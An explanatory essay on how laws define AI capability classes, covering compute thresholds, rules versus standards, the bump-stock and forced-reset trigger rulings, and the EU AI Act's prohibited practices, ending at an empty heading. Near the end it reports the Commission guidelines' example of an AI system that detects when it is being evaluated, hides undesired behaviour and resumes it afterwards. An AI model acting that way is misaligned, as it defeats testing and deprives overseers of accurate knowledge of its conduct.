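# Drawing legal lines between permitted and prohibited AI capability classes

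## What a capability line is and the choices in drawing one

A capability line is a legal boundary between things that the law treats differently because of what they can do. United States federal law draws one between machine guns and semi-automatic rifles. Export controls draw one between computer chips above and below a set performance level. Since 2023, governments have also begun to draw them between ordinary AI models and the most capable ones, mostly by the amount of computation used in training. The devices or AI systems on one side of such a line form a capability class, which the law treats alike.

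People in the field call the most capable general-purpose models of their time "frontier models", but legal texts use other terms. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, used "dual-use foundation models", while the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, treats these phrases as attempts at the same problem but warns that they are not synonyms. A model can meet one legal definition without meeting another.

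Capability lines make up a small part of AI law. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. The subjects range from deepfakes to biased decision-making software to rogue AI. A ban on deceptive election videos, for example, works without measuring how powerful the video generator was.

### What a law can aim at, and what happens at the line

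Lawmakers can regulate an AI system's capabilities, its use, or the company that makes it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the company and raises objections to the alternatives.

Their example of a law aimed at models is SB 1047, a California bill whose coverage depended on training computation and which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. That same month, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's computation threshold. Some dangers also come from outside any model. For example, a developer might guard a secret training method so badly that a foreign government steals it.

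A law aimed at uses of AI can apply very broadly. Under HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement. Users also can't do much about a tendency to deceive that a model picked up in training.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover any developer that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such companies change more slowly than their models do. But a spending test would miss developers who cheaply train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave some role for the other targets, and they discuss a hybrid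 in which a model's properties trigger duties that cover the whole company, so a capability line can still matter in a law about companies.

When a product crosses a capability line, its maker may owe duties or need a licence, or the law may prohibit the product altogether. A product that does not cross the line is free of the law in question. Most AI capability lines in force in December 2026 impose duties. Under the AI Act, the developer of a model above the European threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. California, New York and Illinois also have frontier laws, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes their content in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, as the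 law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

Prohibitions are rare, and Europe's prohibitions concern what a system does to people more than how powerful it is. The United States may be one large exception. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wrote in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, the United States has prohibited releases in practice without publishing a line, and developers have had no text from which to work out which releases are allowed.

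### Rules, standards and their errors

Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, contrasts a speed limit of 65 miles per hour with a law that people drive "no faster than is reasonable". The limit is a rule, because whether a driver broke it depends only on the car's speed, which the driver can read off the dashboard. The reasonable-speed law is a standard, because a judge has to decide afterwards whether the speed was reasonable given the road, the weather and the traffic. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explains that rules usually cost more to write, since the lawmaker has to settle the answers in advance, while standards cost more to follow and apply, since the people doing so have to work out the answers themselves.

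Rules and standards can gradually turn into each other. If judges excuse enough speeding drivers, the speed limit becomes a standard. If a court holds that a flat without heating is never "habitable", and later courts follow it, the standard now contains a rule.

Korobkin's analysis favours rules where similar disputes recur, and standards where cases are few and varied or where the right answer changes over time, as when a safety device that was too expensive last year becomes worth fitting this year. Frontier AI seems to suit standards on those criteria, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten and the technology changes every few months. But developers' need to know the law in advance favours rules. A company about to commit hundreds of millions of dollars to a training run wants to know beforehand whether the law will apply, and a standard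 leaves that to later judgment. People also interpret vague laws in their own favour. Korobkin expects drivers under a reasonable-speed law to consider their own speed reasonable, and there is no obvious reason why AI developers would judge their own models more severely.

The tradeoff for a rule's clarity is that it will be under-inclusive in some cases and over-inclusive in others. An under-inclusive rule misses conduct it was meant to stop. In Korobkin's example, a town forbids noise above 100 decibels after ten at night, and a reveller plays his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour. If he picked 99 because of the rule, this is also threshold gaming, which means designing or reporting something so that it falls just on the less regulated side of a line while keeping most of what the line was meant to restrict. Over-inclusion is the opposite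 error, as when the law makes a manufacturer fit a safety device that its product's design already makes redundant.

Moving the numerical threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and verbal definitions have the same problem. In a handbook on legal definitions of AI, Aspen Digital describes how drafters struggle to avoid both definitions so narrow that companies easily evade them and definitions so broad that they cover ordinary software. It suggests, among other options, leaving AI out of the statute and prohibiting the harmful act, such as discrimination or fraud, regardless of the tool used. That works well for many harms, but it helps less when the concern is the capability itself, before anyone has used it.

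The harm from misclassifying a model depends on the legal consequence of crossing the line. Wrongly applying a reporting duty to a harmless model gives its developer some paperwork and testing to do, while a ban prevents anyone from using it.

### How developers make a model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work into stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and other data, and the model learns to predict what comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity.

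Post-training then teaches the model to do tasks. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model by its developer or someone else, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Post-training used to account for about 1 percent of the computation, by the usual estimate. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. Pretraining loss does not measure the effects of this stage. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, describes loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* as a property of the raw pretrained model, before reinforcement learning has taught it to write code or solve science problems.

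During inference, which means running the finished model, many recent models work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The same model can therefore do more with more computing, which complicates any claim about what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that a test with a capped computing budget can understate the length of the tasks a model can complete. Developers also build models into larger software systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. A drafter has to say whether the line covers the model or the system.

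Laws measure training compute in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. Ball and Ramakrishnan's description of SB 1047, for example, gives the bill's total as a figure "per second". *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example. An Nvidia A100 chip performs 312 trillion operations per second at its rated speed. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 in a week would take roughly 53,000 such chips, and more in practice, because chips seldom run at their rated speed.

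Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access, while others publish the weights, which lets anyone run and alter the model. Developers cannot recall an open-weight model, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open models 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, so a capability that a legal line restricts in closed models may soon be available in open ones.

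### A proxy for a proxy

Lawmakers count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, though these are harmless in themselves, because training compute is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for what lawmakers care about. AI law uses compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* calls these nested proxies and warns that definitions built on them are especially likely to stop serving their purpose. One reason is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it.

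The link between compute and capability rests on scaling laws, which are observed patterns. More pretraining compute predicts lower loss, and lower loss tends to go with greater ability. Better algorithms weaken this link because they achieve the same ability with less compute, and o1-mini showed how much more capable a small model could be than its size would suggest. The link between capability and risk is even weaker. A highly capable model may be well guarded, while a much less capable one could be dangerous because its training data included unpublished details about making biological weapons.

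Drafters accept this because the better measures are harder to use. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and the cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure. Capability can generally be measured only once the model exists. Risk is even harder to measure, since it also depends on who gets the model and what defences they meet.

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, then use tests of the model itself to decide what the developer must do. They would accept precautionary restrictions based on compute if the law allows their removal once they prove unnecessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, arguing that compute is too poor a proxy to determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. On either view, a compute figure alone can justify asking a developer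 for information, but it is a weak basis for a permanent ban.

### Ways to write the definition

A number is only one way to pick out a class. The main options are these:

- By mechanism: how the thing works inside, as with the firing action of a machine gun.
- By purpose: what the thing is for or does to people, as in the AI Act's ban on systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people.
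- By list: named items, as in the US inventory of known chemicals, where any substance missing from the list counts as new.
- By similarity: whatever is close enough to a reference point, as in a 2024 draft of SB 1047 that reached models with "similar or greater performance" than a reference model of that year.
- By number: a threshold, meaning a number at which legal treatment changes, such as a chip's speed or a model's training compute.
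- By test result: what the thing achieves in an evaluation, as where the AI Act refers to "high impact capabilities" and to benchmarks for finding them.
- By convertibility: what someone could turn the thing into, as in the Biden order's coverage of models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks.

A similarity clause extends a list to things substantially like its entries. A modification clause covers things that can be converted into what the definition describes, or the parts that convert them. Most real definitions combine several methods, and it matters a good deal whether they are joined by "and" or "or". The 2024 draft of SB 1047 linked its compute figure to its similarity test with "or", so the class would have grown as training became more efficient. The final version dropped the similarity test and required that training also cost more than $100 million. Because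 a model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, the class would have tended to shrink as computing got cheaper.

### The drafter's questions

The drafter first chooses what the definition should describe. It can be based on how a system works, on its purpose or the human's part in its decisions, or on a list with wording to cover near-copies of the listed items. If the definition is based on a quantity, the drafter needs a measure and a threshold. The measure could be the speed of a chip, the compute behind a model, or something closer to ability, such as pretraining loss or a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

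Someone then has to test which side of the line a model falls on. The result depends on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The law must also cover people who modify a model after it has passed, and specify who interprets its terms and who may change the numerical threshold as the technology changes. If the law would ban a class of AI outright, the drafter must also decide whether any of these definitions is firm enough to support a ban.

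## Defining a class by how it works: machine guns and bump stocks

Since 1934, when Congress passed the National Firearms Act, American law has defined machine guns by mechanism. Under section 5845(b) of the federal tax code, a machine gun is any weapon that, "by a single function of the trigger", shoots "automatically more than one shot" without manual reloading. The definition also covers weapons designed to fire this way, weapons that can be readily restored to do so, and some parts, such as those for converting other guns. The statute does not define "automatically" or "single function of the trigger". In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide what both phrases meant, because bump stocks, a plastic accessory, let ordinary rifles fire about as fast as machine guns.

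Since 1986, federal law has made it a felony to possess or transfer a machine gun, punishable by up to ten years in prison for a first offence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas explained in *National Association for Gun Rights, Inc. v. Garland* (2024) that the only exceptions are for government bodies and for guns that existed and had been registered before 19 May 1986.

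### Automatic and semi-automatic fire

A semi-automatic rifle fires one shot each time the shooter pulls the trigger. It loads the next cartridge itself, but the shooter has to release the trigger and pull it again to fire. A machine gun keeps firing for as long as the shooter holds the trigger down. In her dissent in *Garland v. Cargill*, Justice Sotomayor wrote that an ordinary person can fire about 60 rounds a minute from an AR-15-style semi-automatic rifle, that a professional sport shooter can fire up to 180, and that an M16, the military's standard automatic rifle, fires 700 to 950.

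Bump firing closes much of that gap. The shooter uses the rifle's recoil to help work the trigger rapidly. People can do this without special equipment, though Sotomayor noted that it takes strength and skill and makes precise shooting difficult. A bump stock makes bump firing much easier. It replaces the part of the rifle that rests against the shoulder with a casing in which the rest of the gun can slide. The shooter keeps the trigger finger still and pushes forward with the other hand. A rifle with a bump stock fires 400 to 800 rounds a minute. Its trigger still moves back and forth for every shot, and the legal dispute was over whether that movement mattered.

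### The agency's reversal

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) administers the federal gun laws. It concluded on more than ten occasions, under several administrations, that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. In April 2017 it again reasoned that such a rifle did not operate automatically, because the shooter had to keep pushing it forward, and that each shot required a separate function of the trigger.

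Six months later a gunman with bump stocks on his rifles fired hundreds of rounds into the crowd at a music festival in Las Vegas, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Within days, members of Congress proposed bills to ban bump stocks, but none became law. Senator Dianne Feinstein supported a ban but warned ATF against imposing one by reinterpreting the old statute. She called the agency's analysis "dubious", predicted that manufacturers would exploit it in court, and said that only legislation would work.

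In December 2018, ATF added two sentences to its regulations. One defined terms the statute had left undefined, interpreting "single function of the trigger" as "a single pull of the trigger and analogous motions". The other explicitly classified bump stocks as machine guns. ATF gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender their bump stocks, after which they risked prosecution.

Michael Cargill handed over two bump stocks under protest and sued. A trial court and a federal appeals panel upheld the rule, but the full appeals court reheard the case and reversed. A majority of its judges found the definition at least ambiguous and applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the person who would face punishment.

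### What counts as a function of the trigger

On 14 June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against ATF. Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, used dictionaries to define "function" as the way a thing acts to fulfil its purpose. Under that definition, a function of an ordinary rifle's trigger is the movement that sets off a shot, and the trigger has to reset before it can set off another. A bump stock shortens the time between resets but does not eliminate any. Thomas compared the device to a shooter with a "lightning-fast trigger finger".

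ATF had argued that the shooter pulls the trigger only once and then just keeps pushing the rifle forward. Thomas replied that the same description fits someone who bump fires a rifle without a bump stock, and ATF agreed that an unmodified semi-automatic rifle was not a machine gun. This was the weakest point in the agency's case, because if a shooter's technique could turn many trigger movements into a single function of the trigger, every AR-15 might be a machine gun when fired by someone who knew the technique.

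Thomas separately argued that a gun with a bump stock does not fire "automatically". In his reading, the extra shots must follow from the trigger function alone, and a shooter with a bump stock also has to keep up the right amount of forward pressure. He compared this with the Ithaca Model 37, a pump-action shotgun that fires repeatedly if the user holds down the trigger and works the pump. ATF accepted that the pumping kept the Model 37 from firing automatically, and Thomas saw no relevant difference between that and the forward pressure a bump stock requires.

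Finally, the government argued that this reading made the ban too easy to evade. Thomas answered that the law still had effect because it covered all traditional machine guns. He added that Congress could have tied the definition to rate of fire but chose not to.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, thought the majority focused on the wrong thing. She took a trigger's function to be what it enables a shooter to do, which is to start the gun firing. She had good historical evidence. The president of the National Rifle Association, who proposed the phrase to Congress in 1934, used "a single function of the trigger" interchangeably with a single pull. The House and Senate reports also described the definition in terms of a single pull. When a justice asked Cargill's lawyer for evidence that people in 1934 took the phrase to mean the gun's mechanics, he had none. Machine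 guns of the time had varied internal mechanisms, and some fired at the push of a button, so Sotomayor thought Congress chose the word "function" for its breadth.

She addressed the word "automatically" by pointing out that an M16, like a rifle with a bump stock, stops firing when the shooter stops pressing. The shooter presses backward on the trigger of an M16 and forward on the body of a rifle with a bump stock, and she saw no reason why the direction should matter legally. She also quoted a manufacturer's website that used threshold gaming as a selling point, advertising its bump stocks as "the closest you can get to full auto and still be legal".

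Justice Alito joined the majority and wrote a short concurrence. He had little doubt that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, which implies that the statutory definition covers less than its drafters would have wanted. He voted against ATF anyway because he considered the text clear. Congress could amend the law, he wrote, and perhaps would already have done so if ATF had kept to its earlier position.

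The resulting line can separate very similar products, since a bump stock's legality may depend on whether the shooter's hand or an internal spring pushes the rifle forward. The majority did not rule on bump stocks with springs, but a federal appeals court upheld ATF's decision in 2009 that one of them, the Akins Accelerator, was a machine gun.

ATF took nearly two years to remove the two sentences from its regulations, in a rule published in May 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The agency now relies on the statute and court decisions for the meaning of the disputed terms. It expects makers to produce at least 62,084 bump stocks a year, worth about $20 million. Owners had turned in only about 965 for disposal after the 2018 rule, though others may have destroyed theirs. The statutory definition ATF quoted in 2026 was the one the justices had argued over, so Congress had not made the amendment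 Alito invited.

### Forced-reset triggers

A forced-reset trigger speeds up a semi-automatic rifle differently, by using the gun's own action to return the trigger to its starting position after each shot faster than the usual spring would. Sotomayor wrote in *Garland v. Cargill* that it feels much like an M16 to the shooter, because one pull followed by steady pressure produces continuous fire. But the trigger still moves and resets for every round.

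In July 2021, ATF classified the FRT-15, a forced-reset trigger sold by Rare Breed Triggers, as a machine gun. The company sued in Florida the next month. According to NTD's *Judge Blocks Sale of Trigger Kits*, the company argued that federal law defines a machine gun by its method of firing rather than its speed. ATF sent warning letters to owners and seized triggers, and prosecutors charged some people with possessing them.

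Two federal judges then read the definition in opposite ways within five weeks. In September 2023 Judge Nina Morrison in New York stopped Rare Breed from selling the triggers while its case continued. In a ruling quoted by the Associated Press (2023), she wrote that the government was likely to win and that the company had put "tens of thousands of their customers at risk of criminal prosecution". In October Judge Reed O'Connor in Texas granted gun owners a preliminary injunction against ATF. The judges disagreed only about what the statute meant. The same experts testified in both courts, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas recorded that nobody disputed how the triggers worked.

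O'Connor waited for the bump-stock decision before giving final judgment. In July 2024 he ruled that ATF had exceeded its authority. Bloomberg Law reported in *Rule Expanding ‘Machinegun’ Definition Struck by Texas Judge* (2024) that he said this result followed from the Supreme Court's ruling. If every reset of the trigger begins a new function, it is hard to see how a device that forces a reset after every shot could fire several shots with a single function. Cargill's own lawyer had been more cautious at the Supreme Court, where he placed these triggers among the "harder cases", in which people could disagree about what the trigger is and how it functions.

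The Trump administration ended the litigation with a *Settlement Agreement* (2025), signed on 13 May. The government dropped its appeal in the Texas case and promised not to treat forced-reset triggers as machine guns, provided they work as O'Connor had described, resetting after every round, and are not for handguns. It also agreed to return triggers it had seized. Rare Breed promised not to design triggers for handguns and to enforce its patent against competitors. The Department of Justice (2025) presented the handgun and patent terms as gains for public safety.

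Section 5845(b) does not distinguish handguns from rifles. In the settlement, the parties added their own condition about handguns to the federal line. They also defined a handgun by its mechanism, as a firearm whose magazine loads into the grip that the trigger hand holds. Read literally, this definition excludes a pistol whose magazine sits in front of the grip. The settlement also ended the appeals in the New York and Texas cases, so neither appeals court ruled on which judge had read the statute correctly.

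Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued in June 2025 to make the government resume enforcement. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *State of New Jersey v. Bondi*, the judge doubted that the states had standing, ATF promised not to return triggers to states that prohibit them, and Rare Breed promised not to sell there. The states dropped the case in April 2026 after receiving information that ATF had kept its promise. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Protections Against Forced Reset Trigger Returns in California* (2026), said thousands of triggers were at stake. ATF now tells the public that the FRT-15 is not a machine gun under federal law but that some states have their own bans. New Jersey, for example, prohibits the trigger, while Maine allows it.

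### Definitions by effect

After the Las Vegas shooting, one of the failed Senate bills would have banned devices based on their effect. It covered devices designed "to accelerate the rate of fire of a semiautomatic rifle" and did not mention what the trigger does. Florida enacted a law of this kind in 2018, covering devices that make a gun mimic automatic fire or fire faster than a person could unaided. A legislature could also set a threshold in rounds per minute.

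The table compares the federal test with a ban on devices that increase firing speed and with a hypothetical threshold of 300 rounds a minute. The firing rates come from the opinions in *Garland v. Cargill*.

| Weapon | Rounds per minute | Federal machine-gun test | Ban on speed-increasing devices | Threshold of 300 rounds a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M16 in automatic mode | 700 to 950 | Inside | Outside, because the speed is built in | Inside |
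| AR-15 with an ordinary bump stock | 400 to 800 | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| AR-15 with a forced-reset trigger | Faster than with a normal trigger | Outside, under the Texas ruling | Inside | Depends on the measured rate |
| AR-15 that a skilled person bump fires by hand | Close to some machine guns | Outside | Outside, if no device helps | Depends on who fires it in the test |
| AR-15 that a professional fires normally | Up to 180 | Outside | Outside | Outside |

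A ban on speed-increasing devices would have covered bump stocks and forced-reset triggers without any need to examine how the trigger resets. It would also have spared most rifles, since it applies only to what people add to them. But the Senate bill's phrase "accelerate the rate of fire" sets no minimum increase. Read literally, it could cover a competition trigger that takes a shooter from 60 rounds a minute to 65, if the maker designed it for speed. Florida's comparison with an unaided person avoids some of this excess breadth, but people's unaided firing speeds vary widely, and a few people can bump fire without a device.

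The numerical threshold has a similar difficulty. An AR-15 fires 60 rounds a minute for one person, 180 for another and several hundred for someone who can bump fire it. If the official test uses the best shooter available, the law may prohibit ordinary semi-automatic rifles. If it uses an average shooter, it may allow a gun that fires much faster in expert hands. A threshold also leaves out slow machine guns. A weapon that fired two rounds a second while the shooter held the trigger would reach only 120 a minute but clearly meet the federal definition, which requires only "more than one shot". Makers could also design guns to stay just under the threshold, at 299 rounds a minute.

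The federal test is easier to apply in one respect, because its result does not depend on who is shooting. An examiner can take the gun apart and see whether the trigger resets between shots.

### Architectures and training methods

Defining a class of AI models by mechanism is risky because developers can often produce the same capability by different technical methods. Suppose a law restricted models "trained by reinforcement learning" to break into computer systems. A developer could use distillation, fine-tuning a different model on a restricted model's outputs. The new model might have much of the same skill even though nobody had applied reinforcement learning to it. A judge who reasoned like Thomas might well place it outside the class because of how that particular model was trained, while a judge who reasoned like Sotomayor might place it inside because of the process the developer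 had started.

A definition based on architecture could go wrong just as easily. Most leading language models write text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Diffusion language models start from a rough version of a whole passage and refine it in steps. A law about systems that "generate text by predicting the next token" would miss a diffusion model however capable it was, but would cover the small model that suggests words on a phone keyboard.

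The gun cases support this only by analogy, and guns are in some ways easier to define. Rifle mechanisms change slowly enough that a definition from 1934 still covers every traditional machine gun. AI methods have changed much faster. A definition based only on pretraining would have become less accurate as post-training took up a growing share of the computation, even if no one had tried to evade it.

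Thresholds based on training compute share part of this weakness. For example, o1-mini would probably have fallen outside SB 1047. But these thresholds do not depend on a model's design, because an arithmetic operation counts the same in any architecture.

If the law only requires reporting, a regulator who misses a model loses information but may be able to get it some other way. A gap in a ban lets a company openly sell the capability the ban was meant to stop, as bump-stock makers did. If the law carries criminal penalties, a court that finds the wording ambiguous may also apply the rule of lenity and decide for the developer.

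### Notice and restraint on agencies

There is still a good argument for defining a class by its mechanism, and the best example is what happened to bump-stock owners. ATF had repeatedly called the devices legal, but in 2018 it told owners to destroy them or risk prison, although neither the devices nor the statute had changed. Because the statute defined machine guns by how the trigger works rather than by how dangerous the weapon is, Cargill could ask a court to check the agency's claim against how the device physically works. If the statute had covered any weapon "as dangerous as a machine gun", he would probably have lost, and ATF could have extended the ban to other fast-firing rifles after the next shooting.

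AI developers have similar reasons to want such words. A company knows its model's architecture and training method before training begins, and can ask a lawyer then whether the law applies. An agency with power over "dangerous" models could also change its view after an incident or an election. ATF went from seizing forced-reset triggers to returning them in four years, though a court ruling as well as a change of president led to that reversal.

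But the protection was slow and incomplete. More than five years passed between ATF's rule and the Supreme Court's decision, and owners who kept their bump stocks during that time risked prosecution. The words were also less clear than this argument assumes. Everyone agreed about how bump stocks and forced-reset triggers work, yet judges at every level disagreed about whether the law covered them. Knowing exactly how a device works does not help an owner much if the legal phrase could refer either to the movement of a part or to the act of a person.

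Congress could have prevented the main dispute by adding one sentence to section 5845(b) stating whether a "function of the trigger" means the shooter's act or the trigger's movement. An AI statute that refers to reinforcement learning could likewise state whether it covers a model that learned from the outputs of a model trained that way.

A legislature can also define a class by both mechanism and effect, so that meeting either definition is enough. The mechanism would define the core of the class, which people can check for themselves, and the effects clause would cover other ways of reaching the same result. To protect people from sudden reversals, the law could require the regulator to publish its test method and apply any new classification only to later sales or releases. Gun owners in states with their own bans on rapid-fire devices already live under such a combination, because the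 federal test depends on the trigger and the state laws also cover devices outside that test.

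## Defining a class by purpose or human involvement: Europe's banned AI practices and autonomous weapons

Article 5 of the EU AI Act defines its banned practices by what a system is for or what it does to people. An employer who uses AI to read workers' moods from their faces breaks the law whatever the software's architecture or training method, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by switching techniques. This approach is harder to apply to the many AI systems that have no single purpose. A general-purpose model can describe a landscape, mark an essay and guess that the man in a photograph is angry, and its developer may not have had any of these tasks particularly in mind.

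The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in harmful ways
- exploiting vulnerabilities such as age, disability or poverty
- social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality and then treating them badly in unrelated settings or out of all proportion
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
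- building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping
- inferring emotions at work or in education
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation
- live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement, with some exceptions
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

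The first eight bans have applied since February 2025 and the last since 2 December 2026. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the first eight bans. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the most detailed official account of what the bans cover. Most systems that fall under an exception to a ban are classed as "high-risk" under the Act, and their makers have duties such as risk management and human oversight.

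### Emotion recognition at work

The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban on emotion recognition, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. Under the final version, a regulator has to establish four elements. Someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service specifically to infer emotions, or use it. The system must infer people's emotions. The setting must be a workplace or an educational institution. The purpose must not be medical or safety-related.

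The Act's preamble gives two reasons for the ban. The science behind emotion recognition is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and workers and students have less power than their employers and schools. The second reason explains why the setting matters. In one of the European Commission's examples, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but Article 5 lets it track its customers' anger, even though both could involve the same software and the same phone call.

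Under the guidelines, "workplace" includes job interviews, volunteering and online work, and the exceptions for medical and safety uses are narrow. The medical exception covers only therapy with certified medical devices, so a system for spotting burnout among staff is still banned. The safety exception covers only protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use emotion recognition to prevent theft. An employer may measure the stress of someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not then use the data to judge that person's performance.

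Several borderline cases depend on what counts as an emotion. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but it may not use software to infer that they are happy. Detecting a driver's fatigue is lawful because fatigue is a physical state. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but not if the software also infers that they are anxious. The Commission anticipated an obvious workaround and applies the ban to a smile count once someone uses it to infer emotions. To enforce this, a regulator would have to find out what a manager did with the count.

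The most questionable part of the guidelines is that they limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The ban itself does not mention biometric data. The Commission took the limit from the Act's general definition of emotion recognition systems. As a result, the ban covers software that infers anger from the way an employee types, but not from the words typed. Language models can easily detect tone in text, so this interpretation may leave out the cheapest way to monitor a workforce's moods. Data protection and employment law still apply to such monitoring, but Article 5's fines would not.

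Some systems will read employees' emotions by accident. A camera used to detect aggressive behaviour in a football crowd will also record the stadium's security staff. The Commission would leave such a system outside the ban because its main objective is to watch the crowd, but only if the operator takes precautions and the staff do not suffer as a result.

### Untargeted scraping of faces

Article 5(1)(e) prohibits supplying or using AI to build or enlarge a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping (automatic collection) of faces from the internet or security cameras. The European Commission compares untargeted scraping to a "vacuum cleaner". Its main example is a company that collects photographs of faces from social media, converts each face into a mathematical representation, and lets customers upload a picture to look for a match. This description closely fits Clearview AI,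 an American company that sells such searches to police forces.

A search for one criminal, or for a defined group of trafficking victims, is targeted and therefore outside the ban. To prevent companies from evading the ban by scraping one group after another until they have covered everybody, the guidelines also prohibit step-by-step scraping if the end result is functionally the same as untargeted scraping from the start.

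The ban does not cover voice recordings, or face collections used only to train an image generator, because such a generator does not identify anyone. Yet the guidelines say that a collection counts as a facial recognition database if it can be used for recognition, even if that is not its only purpose. A large set of faces gathered to train an image generator could often be used for recognition too. An exempt collection differs from a banned one mostly in how its owner uses it, and the owner can change that use later without collecting new pictures.

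The ban also does not cover databases that existed before it, provided their owners stop expanding them through untargeted face scraping. However, the Commission considers such scraping unlawful under European data protection law in any case. Article 5 adds heavier fines and covers companies that supply the scraping tools.

### One model, many purposes

The bans apply to general-purpose systems as well as specialised ones. Suppose a developer sells access to a model that can interpret video, and an employer connects it to office webcams to get a daily report on each worker's mood. The employer's use breaks Article 5, even if the developer's terms forbade it. The European Commission reads "use" to include any misuse that amounts to a banned practice, whether or not the developer could have foreseen it.

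The developer's responsibility is lighter, since it may not know where its customers use the model or whether the medical exception applies. The Commission expects the developer to exclude banned uses in its terms, give customers suitable instructions, and act if it learns that a particular customer is misusing the model. If a third company packaged the same model as a mood monitor for personnel departments, it would break the ban by placing the product on the market, even if no employer had used it yet.

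This division depends heavily on the phrase "intended purpose". The Act defines it as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A regulator can easily use those documents against a company that advertises a banned function, but a careful company can leave the function out of them. It could sell the mood monitor as a customer-service tool and let employers use it on their own staff. The regulator would then need other evidence, such as sales emails or a customer list with many personnel departments on it.

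Who is responsible depends on how each ban is worded. The scraping ban covers putting a system into service "for this specific purpose". The Commission takes this to mean that a general scraping tool is not illegal just because someone could build a face database with it. The ban on live biometric identification applies only to use, so responsibility falls on the police force that runs the system, not the company that sold it.

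The ban on manipulation depends least on intent. It covers systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The objective may belong to the provider, the business using the system, or the system itself. If there was no such objective, the effect is enough. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot, designed to encourage healthy habits, that pushes vulnerable users to exercise without rest until one has a heart attack. Even if the provider intended none of this, the ban applies if the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in such a harmful way and the provider has not taken appropriate preventive measures.

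The same reading covers some deception that nobody designed. The guidelines mention a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. Article 5 may prohibit such a system if it is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. An ordinary false answer from a language model usually falls outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards.

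### The 2026 ban on intimate images

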